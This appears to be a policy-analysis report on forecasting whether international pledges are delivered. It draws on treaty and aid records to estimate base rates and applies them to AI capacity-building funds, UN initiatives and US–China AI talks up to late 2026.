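Russia failed to pay its early debts to the ozone fund mostly because its economy had collapsed and it did not have the money. More time or a smaller bill can help a country that cannot pay. The United States had fuel for Tarapur but decided not to send it all, so an extra year would have made little difference. Inability and unwillingness can also combine. COVAX could not deliver vaccines on time partly because India would not allow exports from a factory there that made them.

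Forecasters can test a promise's wording by asking what a government would have to do to break it. A government would probably break Article 66.2 of TRIPS only if it offered no incentives at all, so a forecaster could reasonably give such a promise a 95% chance of compliance but a very low chance of delivering much.

Chayes and Chayes treat ambiguity as a mostly innocent cause of non-compliance, but they also observe that negotiators who cannot agree often choose a formula that each side can interpret as it likes. Vague wording in technology promises is often a sign that providers were unwilling from the start. The home governments of seabed-mining companies, for example, stayed out of the treaty until the compulsory rule was gone.

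### What fifteen cases cannot establish

It is impossible to tell from the table how much any one cause, such as a fixed payment share, raises the chance of delivery. The table has eight possible causes, which would make 256 combinations even if each had only two values, but it has only 15 rows. Several of those rows are also related, since the two North Korean promises belong to one agreement and the same pandemic affected both vaccine promises.

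The number of rows is also partly arbitrary. Splitting the North Korean deal into oil and reactors produces one partial result and one failure, while splitting the IAEA's decade into separate years would produce ten successes. Chayes and Chayes raise a similar problem when they ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for three neighbours' borders against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

The selection is also biased towards famous cases. Scholars study the ozone treaty because it worked and the North Korean deal because it collapsed, but a training programme that ran for five years as planned attracts much less attention. Shepherd notes that more than 80 international instruments contain measures on transferring environmental technology. Only a few of them appear here, and deals that governments considered too risky to sign do not appear at all.

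The ozone treaty shows that private ownership does not always prevent delivery, and TRIPS shows that regular reporting does not always produce evidence of results. These cases don't show how often each cause matters. To find out, researchers would need to choose treaties at random from a long list and have someone code the causes without knowing the outcomes.

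## Calculating a starting probability from the historical record

Nobody has yet drawn such a random sample of treaties, so a forecaster has to start from existing counts. In those counts, providers delivered anywhere from about a quarter to more than all of what they promised. The range is wide because the counts cover different promises and use different definitions of success.

### Choosing a reference class

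Suppose a government announces at a summit that it will spend $50 million over three years training AI staff in African ministries. That pledge belongs to at least two reference classes: summit promises and money pledges. A promise to license chip designs would belong with technology-transfer obligations, and an offer of model access in return for inspections would belong with exchanges of technology for restraint.

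| Reference class | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All treaties | Hundreds of studies | Mixes tariffs with torture, and measures effects instead of delivery |
| Summit promises | Decades of scores on one scale | Many concern policy at home, and partial compliance earns half marks |
| Money pledges | Exact sums | Reveals little about technology that firms own |
| Technology-transfer duties | Similar legal wording | Very few cases with measurable results |
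| Technology for restraint | Similar incentives | A handful of cases, all nuclear |

A narrower class resembles the pledge more closely but contains fewer cases, so chance has more influence on the result. For yes-or-no outcomes, the typical error from chance is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the true rate and n is the number of cases. If the true rate is 50%, the typical error is 5 percentage points with 100 cases and 25 points with four.

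Sometimes narrowing the reference class hardly changes the estimate. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, puts the G7's average compliance at 78% for all subjects and 74% for climate, based on 103 commitments. It also reports 74% for digital commitments, which are closer to AI, but from only 22 of them. The four-point gap between digital commitments and the overall average could easily be due to chance.

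The best way to choose a class is to consider how the pledge would most likely fail. The $50 million for training depends mainly on a finance ministry, so money pledges are the natural comparison. A licensing promise depends on a company's consent, which is hard to predict from donors' payment records. Choosing the class before looking up its rate also helps, because a forecaster who sees the rates first may be tempted to pick a class that supports a view they already hold.

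### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest evidence is the 2022 review behind Poirier and Hoffman's finding that only trade and finance treaties consistently work. They and their colleagues gathered the 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and converted the results to a common statistical scale. In the other five policy areas they examined, enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion) was associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to have weaker effects, which is discouraging for promises made at the UN.

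These results are about treaties' effects, not compliance, so they do not justify a low base rate for pledges being honored. "No measurable effect" also includes treaties that nobody has studied well. The finding is more relevant to the last stage of delivery, when working chips or trained officials are supposed to produce lasting capacity.

A forecaster might also give ratification less weight, because studies found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments more than the later legal steps do.

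### Scores for summit promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded summit promises every year since 1996. Its analysts give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They convert the average score S into a percentage with

P = 50 × (S + 1).

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and reported average compliance of 80%. Of the 160 individual scores, 106 (66%) were for full compliance, 45 (28%) for partial compliance and 9 (6%) for failure. The average is higher than the share of full compliance because it gives half credit for partial compliance. If every member had only started work on every commitment, the average would have been 50%.

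Average compliance scores for G20 pledges can be higher than the share of members that complied fully, because they also give credit for partial compliance. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) found average compliance of 70% across 13 of 174 commitments, but only half of the individual scores were for full compliance. On a promise to mobilise finance for poorer countries through the World Bank, the average was 63%, although only five of the 20 members assessed had complied fully and the other 15 had complied partly.

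The way analysts select commitments probably raises both averages. The G20 analysts, for example, choose commitments that they can measure and that members can at least partly fulfil within a year, which excludes slow projects such as building a data centre. Loosely worded promises also raise the averages. G7 members scored 94% on a promise only to "work with" developing countries to close digital divides.

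The scores are more useful for comparing providers. Brazil and the European Union scored 92% on the Rio commitments, while the United States scored 27%. A forecaster who knows only that a pledge came from a G20 summit would miss that difference.

### Money pledged and paid after emergencies

Donors at conferences on wars and disasters pledge exact sums, but published delivery rates vary widely. In 2015 Oxfam compared pledges with payments for three recovery conferences.

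| Conference | Pledged ($ billion) | Paid ($ billion) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 2007 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 49% |
| Haiti, 2010 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 56% |
| Gaza, 2014 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 27.5% |
| **Total** | **16.4** | **7.7** | **47%** |

The Gaza figure covers only about seven months, so some of that money may just have been late. Haiti's donors had years to pay, but 11 of the 47 had still sent nothing.

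Oxfam chose these conferences because it could track their money, and donors may have delivered a smaller share of their pledges at conferences without records. Six months after donors pledged $5.8 billion for Ebola recovery in West Africa, Oxfam found that they had not assigned $1.9 billion of it to any country. Oxfam could not establish how much of the rest had arrived.

At the Syria conference of May 2024, donors pledged €3.85 billion in grants for that year. They had paid €2.79 billion, or 73%, by the end of the year, according to the European Commission's *Supporting Syria and the Region* (2025). The report's figure for money "contributed" is higher, at €4.93 billion or 128% of the pledge, because it includes money that donors had committed or contracted but not yet paid.

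Even the 73% figure overstates how well donors kept their pledges, because Germany's overpayment partly offsets the Commission's shortfall. Germany paid €1.14 billion against a pledge of €456 million, while the Commission, the largest donor, had paid only €40 million of its €1.56 billion. If each donor's payments count only up to the amount it pledged, the share falls to 48%, close to Oxfam's average. Most of the unpaid money was late rather than cancelled, because the Commission had already committed or contracted its full pledge.

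The fulfilment rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. Hudson's *Promises kept, promises broken* compared aid commitments with payments and found that, on average, donors met almost all commitments within two years. A commitment in aid statistics is normally a firm, written obligation, so this figure excludes the weakest announcements. Infrastructure aid had very long delays, so pledged data centres may be delayed too.

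### The Green Climate Fund and the missing American pledges

The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, publishes what each government has pledged and paid. Its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists $9.32 billion in pledges for the first funding round, which began in 2014, and $9.31 billion paid, which suggests that governments paid nearly everything they pledged.

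However, the list shows an American pledge of $2 billion, when the United States had promised $3 billion. Including the other $1 billion lowers the share paid to 90%. Of the 49 governments and regions that pledged, 46 paid in full. The other three were the United States, Colombia and Peru, and the last two fell short by small amounts.

President Biden pledged another $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2023. Changemakr Asia reports that the United States delivered $2 billion of the $6 billion it promised in total, partly because Congress has to approve the payments. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion (Mathiesen, 2025, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*). No pledge to the fund had been rescinded before (Mersie, 2025, *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing*). The United States left the fund in January 2026 (Green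 Climate Fund, 2026).

The United States made no pledge in the second round. By July 2026, donors to that round had paid $9.85 billion of $9.87 billion, and only Italy still owed anything.

The current round is doing worse. The fund lists $10.5 billion in pledges. Donors have signed agreements for $10.0 billion of that and paid $5.5 billion, and much of the rest is not yet due. But the list omits the American pledge of $3 billion and still shows Britain's pledge of £1.6 billion in full. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) reports that Britain told the fund in May that it would halve its pledge. Even if every other donor pays in full, the fund will receive only about 70% of what governments originally promised for this round.

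A forecaster should therefore base the denominator on pledges recorded when they were made, because a provider's current list may omit those that failed. The British cut also shows that a signed agreement can fail, though the American cancellations were much larger.

### Laplace's rule

With only a few cases, the raw share of successes is a poor forecast. If neither of two past promises succeeded, the raw share is 0%, but nobody should conclude that success is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple correction in the 18th century:

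probability = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the historical record. It follows from assuming that, before seeing any cases, every true rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the weight on a rate p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the weighted average of p is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

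Suppose two of nine past promises arrived in full and on time. Laplace's rule of succession, (successes + 1) ÷ (promises + 2), gives a starting probability of 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. If three others arrived late or only in part, and those also count as successes, the probability rises to 6 ÷ 11, or 55%.

Of the 15 promises compared in the previous section, 13 have a known result. Three were "full" (at least 90% delivered on time), five were "partial" (at least a quarter delivered, but late or incomplete) and five were "little". The count excludes the other two, the technology promises in TRIPS and the climate convention, because nobody can measure how far they were kept.

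| Group | Known cases | Full | Laplace estimate | Full or partial | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All promises | 13 | 3 | 27% | 8 | 60% |
| Money, including the ozone grants | 5 | 2 | 43% | 4 | 71% |
| Vaccine doses | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 75% |
| Technology-transfer duties | 2 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Technology for restraint | 4 | 0 | 17% | 2 | 50% |

The 25% for technology-transfer duties comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption, since there are as many imaginary cases as real ones. A better starting point is the record of the other promises. Three of those 11 were "full", for a Laplace estimate of 31%. If that estimate gets the weight of four cases, which is a judgement, the result is

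(0 + 4 × 0.31) ÷ (2 + 4) ≈ 21%.

More weight on the broader record would move the estimate toward 31%, and less would move it toward zero. The weight should depend on how similar the promises in that record are to the one being forecast. Chemical companies' refusal to license HFC-134a on acceptable terms is better evidence about AI model designs than the G7's vaccine donations are, so a small weight seems right.

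### Multiplying across the stages

The earlier example of the stages of delivery gave every step the same 80% chance. A real forecast needs a separate chance for each stage:

P(in use) = P(committed) × P(budgeted | committed) × P(paid out | budgeted) × P(in use | paid out).

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(budgeted | committed) is the chance that a pledge is budgeted given that it has become a legal commitment. This may be very different from the chance across all pledges.

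In an invented example, 50 of 100 pledges come from serious providers and have a 90% chance of passing each of four stages. The other 50 come from half-hearted providers and have a 30% chance at each stage. On average, 60% pass the first stage. A forecaster who assumed that 60% would pass every stage would predict that 0.6⁴, or 13%, would end up in use, but the expected share is about 33%.

The pass rates at the four stages are 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%, which multiply to a 33% chance that a pledge will be honored. The rates rise because most half-hearted pledges fail early, leaving a larger share of serious ones. Treating the stages as independent, with a 60% pass rate at each, would make the forecast far too pessimistic.

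Success in delivery can also make successful use less likely. Some governments delivered COVID-19 vaccines that were close to expiring, which helped them meet their pledges but made the doses harder to use. A company could likewise hand over its old AI chips just before a deadline. In such cases, early delivery figures would make a forecaster too optimistic about use.

Forecasters can also easily count the same risk twice. The 27% from the coded comparison already reflects promises that failed for lack of money, so multiplying it by the chance that parliament will approve the budget would lower the estimate a second time for that risk.

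### Errors that distort the count

Famous failures are easier to remember than payments that arrived on schedule. The cancelled American pledges made headlines, but few people outside the field noticed that donors to the Green Climate Fund's second round paid almost everything they had pledged. A pledge at the 2021 UN climate conference to spend $1.7 billion on the land rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities also went largely unnoticed. Donors had delivered $2.35 billion by 2025, according to a funders' report described in Eco-Business' *Global forest rights funding grows, but direct access lags*. Forecasters can best avoid overcounting failures by starting from a complete list, such as every pledge made at one conference, and looking up each result.

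Counting one promise several times can distort the estimate even more. If we counted each of the ten years of the IAEA's cooperation fund separately, the money group in the table would have 11 full successes in 14 cases, and its estimate would rise from 43% to 75%. The same institution, donors and billing system produced all ten results, so they are much weaker evidence than results from ten separate pledges would be.

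Ignoring partial delivery makes the record look worse than it is. COVAX failed the strict threshold even though it delivered more than 900 million doses by its deadline. But giving every partial result half credit, as the summit scores do, would treat those doses the same as a plan that a ministry had only begun to discuss. Asking about several thresholds of delivery, as in the chip example, avoids both errors.

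Laplace's rule gives 26.7% for the 13 known cases, but the data don't justify that much precision. Under the rule's own assumptions, there is an 80% chance that the true rate is between about 13% and 42%, and even that range is too narrow because the 13 promises are not a random sample. Two of the three "full" results are also debatable, and reclassifying both as "partial" would cut the estimate to 13%.

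### Starting ranges

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, not results from a formula. They apply to a promise that the provider has just announced with a stated amount and date, and they cover whether the promised support arrives, not whether it is used.

| Type of promise | At least 90% arrives on time | At least 25% arrives, even if late | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular payments to an existing fund, with fixed shares | 65–85% | 95–99% | IAEA and ozone funds, flu-vaccine makers |
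| Money from one named government | 45–70% | 80–95% | Green Climate Fund, emergency conferences |
| Joint money target with no fixed shares | 10–30% | 50–75% | Climate finance, plant treaty |
| Training or advice with a budget and a host | 50–75% | 85–95% | IAEA and seabed training; thin evidence |
| Equipment or other goods, given free | 25–50% | 65–85% | Vaccine donations; thin evidence |
| Technology that would help the recipient compete with its owner | 2–10% | 10–25% | HFC-134a, seabed mining |
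| Technology in exchange for restraint | 5–20% | 35–60% | Tarapur, North Korea, peaceful nuclear explosions |

The first two ranges are somewhat lower than the older payment records would justify, because donors have become less dependable. Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that new pledges of public climate funding had fallen by more than 70% in 2026. This suggests that budgets are under pressure, although it isn't evidence that governments are breaking earlier pledges. Governments under pressure may also cut existing pledges, as Britain has already done.

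The range for technology that would create a competitor is well below the 21% calculated above. Most of that 21% came from promises of money and goods, which providers had much less reason to withhold.

A vague summit promise does not fit the table because it has no amount. Analysts found at least partial compliance in more than 90% of the G7 and G20 scores, so a forecast of whether a government will do something to "support" AI capacity could start at 90%. This starting probability gives almost no information about how much help will arrive.

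The $50 million training pledge is money from one government and, if it has a host, also a training programme. A forecaster might start with a 60% chance that the pledge is delivered in full and on time. If 70% (an invented figure) of programmes delivered in full and on time leave most trainees in jobs where they use the training, the chance of both outcomes is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

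## How AI capacity-building pledges have fared so far

Few of the best-known AI pledges have one payer, an amount and a deadline, as the hypothetical $50 million training pledge did, and most of the money for the largest schemes has no committed funder. By December 2026 some governments, companies and UN agencies had held training courses and opened an online directory, but the multi-billion-dollar funds were still plans.

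### Calls and targets

In a pledge, the provider commits its own resources. A call is a request for money from others, and a target is a sum that someone hopes to raise. News reports often treat all three as promises. The four schemes below were calls or targets on 5 December 2026.

| Scheme | Who announced it | Amount | Deadline | Status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund (Kigali, April 2025) | Governments at an African AI summit | $60 billion | None | Resolution to establish it (summit declaration) |
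| Global Fund for AI (New Delhi, February 2026) | UN Secretary-General | $3 billion | None | Outline design and appeals for support (UN report, speeches) |
| AI 10 Billion (Nairobi, February 2026) | African Development Bank and UNDP | $1 billion a year for ten years | 20 countries by end of 2027 | Preparing to start in five countries (press release) |
| Regional pools of AI chips (Bridgetown, November 2026) | Summit participants | None | None | Proposal (news report) |

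The Kigali fund is meant to combine public, private and philanthropic money. The 2025 United Nations financing report warned that several recent announcements had no clear source of funds. For comparison, it cites the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, one of the most successful funds of its kind, which has paid out a little over $65 billion since 2002. The Kigali fund would need almost as much for AI in Africa alone. According to the report, even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, the recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

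The UN's own fund has moved slowly. An advisory body recommended it in September 2024, and the outline design followed in July 2025. Guterres announced the $3 billion target in New Delhi in February 2026, noting that this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). That July, he said he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund (L'Orient Today, *UN chief urges global AI governance*). He also promised to present recommendations "soon" (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

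AI 10 Billion takes its name from $1 billion a year over a decade. UNDP describes its role as "orchestrating" this money, which it says governments, development banks and private investors already have but need a shared focus to use. In each country, the two organisations plan to study where AI could raise productivity, get projects ready for financing, and bring investors together. This work could be useful, but investors might have spent much of the $1 billion a year anyway, and in October the organisers were still inviting funders to join.

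The Bridgetown summit on AI safety gave forecasters even less to score. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers expected pledges but planned no negotiated outcome. The summit issued a Call to Action urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

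Sharing chips makes sense for small countries that could not keep a data centre busy on their own. But they would have to agree on who hosts the chips, who pays for the electricity and whose work runs first, and a real pledge would name a host and a number of GPUs.

### Pledges with a named provider

Other promises have an identifiable provider, although the amounts are smaller or harder to define. In the table below, "unclear" means that the provider may have delivered the help, but no one has published a usable total.

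| Promise | Provider | Amount | Deadline | Furthest stage reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital package for Kenya (May 2024) | Microsoft and G42 | $1 billion | Cloud region within two years of final contracts | Announced; later stages unclear | Company announcement |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (September 2024) | US State Department and eight companies | Over $100 million | None | Announced; payments unclear | Joint announcement |
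| Global AI Opportunity Fund (September 2024) | Google | $120 million | None | Announced; payments unclear | Company announcement |
| AI training for developing countries (September 2024) | China | Ten programmes | End of 2025 | Partly delivered; total unclear | Government statements |
| AI training in India (January 2025) | Microsoft | 10 million people, later raised to 20 million | 2030 | 5.6 million trained by December 2025 | Company's own count |
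| Hamburg Declaration (June 2025) | Each signatory | Varies | Varies | Signed; later stages vary | Signatories' statements |
| Online AI platform | UN agencies | One platform | 16 December 2025 | In use | Public directory |
| AI skills training | UN-led coalition | 10,000 people | 31 December 2025 | In progress in January 2026 | UN progress page |
| Network of capacity-building centres | UN and host countries | No sum | None | More than 20 countries have nominated centres | UN statement |
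| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | China and other members | No sum | None | Launched with 29 signatories | News report |

The American partnership brought together Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They promised developing countries access to models, computing credits, training and help building local datasets. The announcement set no common deadline, and each company described its own contribution. The following year the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the agency that had run most American development programmes. The companies could still hand out credits without USAID, so its closure is a reason to lower a forecast but not to assume that nothing arrived.

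Microsoft's training in India seems very likely to meet its target, at least by the company's own count. It is harder to say who should count as trained, because a two-hour online course and a year's study could each add one person to the total. In the Kenyan package, the two-year period for opening the cloud region starts only when the parties sign final agreements, so a delay in signing also delays the deadline. A forecast about the cloud region therefore needs its own calendar date.

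At the time of the New Delhi summit, Microsoft also said it was on pace to invest $50 billion by 2030 in bringing AI to the Global South. That spending was already under way, and much of it is presumably for data centres that will sell services to paying customers. Microsoft will probably spend the money, but it is hard to see how much the announcement added. The summit's declaration, which more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed, was voluntary.

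China has offered courses and has now also set up an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and launched a year later. That is quick for an international body and much quicker than the UN has been with its fund. Rivalry with the United States gives China a reason to make the organisation look useful. But we can't tell from Mills's count of 29 signatories how much any member will pay. The IAEA's record would be a sensible comparison if members agree to fixed contributions, but if China pays most of the organisation's costs, a forecaster should look at China's own aid budget instead.

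China has also nominated a centre for the UN's capacity-building network. South Asian Herald (2026) quotes Guterres as saying he was pleased with how member states had responded to his call for the network. Unsurprisingly, they responded faster than they did to his appeal for money, since a government can nominate an existing university institute at almost no cost. The network might still help if its centres share courses or computing time, so it makes sense to count what they share rather than the number of nominations.

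Germany's development ministry and UNDP launched the Hamburg Declaration in 2025. Its signatories made separate commitments, so a single score can't cover the whole declaration. A forecaster has to pick one signatory and one of its commitments, then track whether the signatory honors it.

### Deadlines that have already passed

All these pledges may be too young to judge. Even the ozone fund took three years to set up, and the Kigali resolution is only 20 months old, so it can't be called a failure yet. It is also far too early to know whether any of these schemes will build lasting skills.

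But a few deadlines have passed. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement, UN members promised to support AI capacity-building. The UN's page tracking this promise, *Objective 5.7*, listed seven milestones due in 2025. By January 2026 the UN had marked three conferences and two reports as completed. The two milestones that would give people in developing countries something to use, an online platform and the training of 10,000 people, were still "in progress".

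The platform has probably launched since then. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a searchable UN AI Resource Hub of more than 800 projects, organised by a standard taxonomy. This closely matches the milestone. The UN's progress page gave no figure for people trained, so the promise to train 10,000 remains unresolved.

A tracker can also make a promise look better kept than it is. In the same agreement, governments stressed the importance of more investment in AI capacity and asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to raise it. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* tracks this with a single milestone, submitting a report on financing options. The UN submitted the report, so the objective has a perfect score even though the milestone required no investment.

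China's ten training programmes were also due by the end of 2025. China held workshops for foreign officials, but a forecaster would need a dated list of the programmes to tell whether it ran all ten on time.

The objection that these pledges are too young to judge is therefore right about most of the money and nearly all of the capacity. It is weaker for pledges that name no payer, because the people announcing them could have named one on the first day. A pledge with no deadline can always be called too young to judge unless the forecaster sets a date.

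### Why access does not create capacity by itself

Even if pledges are delivered promptly, countries may not be able to use what they receive. The UN's scientific panel wrote in its November 2026 brief on capacity-building that a country can use existing AI systems, adapt open models or build its own. According to Xinhua's summary of the brief, the results of all three approaches depend on data, suitable computing power, skills, working practices and institutions.

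The panel found that data has the highest reuse value of these but currently receives the least investment. A good collection of local-language recordings could improve a farming advice line this year and a clinic's software the next, while chips become outdated quickly. Pledges tend to emphasise chips and trainees, perhaps because both are easy to count and photograph.

According to the brief, countries that never receive a frontier model can still adapt open language models at modest cost, using rented computing power and local data. UNIN reports that AI applications designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. A small grant for a well-chosen application could therefore do more than a large donation of computing credits that nobody has the skills to use.

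The gap in use is still wide. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites the brief's finding that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained the pattern in a United Nations statement on an earlier report by the panel: "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

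The ability to respond when something goes wrong is even scarcer. Gill told reporters before the Bridgetown summit that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues). A health ministry in a low-income country could get free access to an excellent model but have no team to help if an attacker breaks into it.

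The 2025 United Nations report offers one way to measure capacity. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". A country in the lowest tier typically has weak infrastructure, few experts and no workable AI strategy. A country in the second tier has basic computing power in a university or ministry, early pilot projects and a small pool of professionals. The Global Fund's proposed purpose is to move a group of countries from the lowest tier to the second in two to four years. Whether they make that move would be a good test of the last stage of delivery if someone first set the minimum number of professionals for the second tier.

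Claims of success need the same care. The report presents a German training course for officials as a success because over 87% of its graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But governments that were already writing a strategy were probably the most likely to send officials. Without a comparison group, the figure does not show how many strategies resulted from the course.

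### Forecasting the Global Fund for AI

The first of the three questions set earlier is whether, by the end of 2027, the UN will legally establish a fund mainly for AI capacity. The estimate below multiplies three judged probabilities, each assuming that the previous step has happened.

1. Formal recommendations reach UN members by mid-2027: 85%. Guterres has promised them, and an outline design already exists. But he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, and his successor may want to start again.
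2. The General Assembly or a UN office agrees to a separate fund: 60%. Most UN members are developing countries that could benefit, and no country has a veto in the Assembly. The main alternative is to use the UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund, which Gill, who chairs its steering committee, calls a "reliable platform for joint programming and fundraising".
3. The resolution or terms of reference are final by the end of 2027: 85%. Setting up a trust fund is fairly quick once people agree on it. The Cali Fund, for example, opened the year after governments agreed to create it.

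The result is 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.85, or about 43%.

Raising the money is much harder. The second question is whether the fund will have received $3 billion in cash by the end of 2028, with lower thresholds of $100 million and $1 billion.

If the UN creates the fund on time, it might have a 40% chance of raising $100 million. Raising that much is possible, since the loss and damage fund had collected more than four times as much by March 2026. But new climate pledges have fallen sharply, and the Cali Fund shows how little companies may give when giving is voluntary. The United States is an unlikely donor. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports President Trump's complete opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift toward "global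 governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Both men were objecting to control of AI, not to aid, but their remarks suggest little interest in contributing to a UN fund.

If the fund reaches $100 million, it has perhaps a 15% chance of reaching $1 billion by the end of 2028. That increase would probably require an unusually large gift from China, a Gulf state or an AI company. If the fund does reach $1 billion, it has perhaps a 25% chance of reaching $3 billion by the same deadline, since a large first donor might attract others but little time would remain.

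The UN's ideas for new ways to raise money do not change this much. One is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The UN report compares the idea with an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health in the nearly two decades since 2006.

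The third question is whether the fund will have paid out $1 billion by the end of 2030. If it has $100 million by the end of 2028, it might have a 25% chance of raising $1 billion by early 2030, and then a 30% chance of paying it out by the deadline, less than a year later. The overall chance is 0.43 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30, or about 1.3%.

| Assumption | Fund created by end of 2027 | $100 million received by end of 2028 | $1 billion received by end of 2028 | $3 billion received by end of 2028 | $1 billion paid out by end of 2030 |
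|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 43% | 17% | 3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| New Secretary-General prefers the existing fund (second step falls from 60% to 20%) | 14% | 6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| General Assembly creates the fund | 100% | 40% | 6% | 1.5% | 3% |
| One donor signs an agreement to give $1 billion | 90% | 72% | 61% | 15% | 19% |

The last row changes several estimates, because a signed gift would make the UN more likely to create the fund and other donors more likely to join. It assumes an 80% chance of $100 million if the fund exists, and then an 85% chance of $1 billion by the end of 2028 or 90% by early 2030. The other estimates stay the same.

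The creation of the fund would be big news, but it should change a forecast about the $3 billion far less than a single large donor would, and in fact barely at all. The decimals only show the arithmetic, and a sensible forecaster would say "about 1%" for both the $3 billion and the $1 billion in payments. These estimates are far below the 10–30% starting range for joint money targets because that range is for money that providers have promised.

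A fund that the UN created in 2028 could still meet the later deadlines. But it would have so little time to raise money that this possibility would add only about one percentage point to the chance of raising $100 million, and almost nothing to the chances of raising larger sums.

### A modest promise and a very large one

AI 10 Billion's plan to expand from five countries to 20 by the end of 2027 is much easier to carry out than its plan for $1 billion a year. Forecasters could ask whether the African Development Bank or UNDP will report, by 30 June 2028, that the initiative had begun work in at least 20 countries by the end of 2027. The starting range for training or advice with a budget and a host is 50–75%. UNDP already has offices across Africa, and a country analysis costs little. But the organisers were still looking for funders in October 2026 and would have to quadruple the number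 of countries in little more than a year. An estimate of 50% seems reasonable for 20 countries, and 75% for at least ten.

"Begun work" might mean only that officials had held a meeting. If the question instead required a published analysis for each of the 20 countries, the estimate should fall to about 35%.

Suppose the question is whether the Kigali fund will have paid out $1 billion, one-sixtieth of its target, by the end of 2030. The fund might have a 25% chance of existing as a legal body by the end of 2028. If it does, its chance of raising $1 billion in cash by early 2030 is perhaps 15%, because no government has said how much it will pay, but development banks and private investors might contribute. If it raises the money, the chance of paying it out in time is about 50%, since a few large data centres could use it up quickly. Multiplying these gives about 2%. The chance of raising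 the full $60 billion in cash by the end of 2030 is close to zero.

There is perhaps a 5% chance that the fund's backers will announce that they "mobilised" $60 billion by 2030, counting every private data centre in Africa. As with climate finance, most of the difference between that total and a stricter count would come from how broadly they defined "mobilised".

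## Forecasting a bargain that trades AI access for safety commitments

The pledges covered so far require almost nothing from the recipient. An access-for-cooperation bargain would require safety commitments in return, and two versions need separate forecasts. In one, the United States or China would provide AI access to countries without frontier developers, such as Malaysia or Malawi. In the other, the United States and China would deal with each other, and each would worry that it was helping its main rival.

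Neither bargain was close to being agreed in late 2026. None of the reported outcomes of that year's three US–China summits offered access in return for safety commitments. According to press accounts, the AI resolution that a UN committee approved in November didn't either.

### US–China talks and the UN vote

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). Officials also proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

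Xi then visited Washington, where he called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count.

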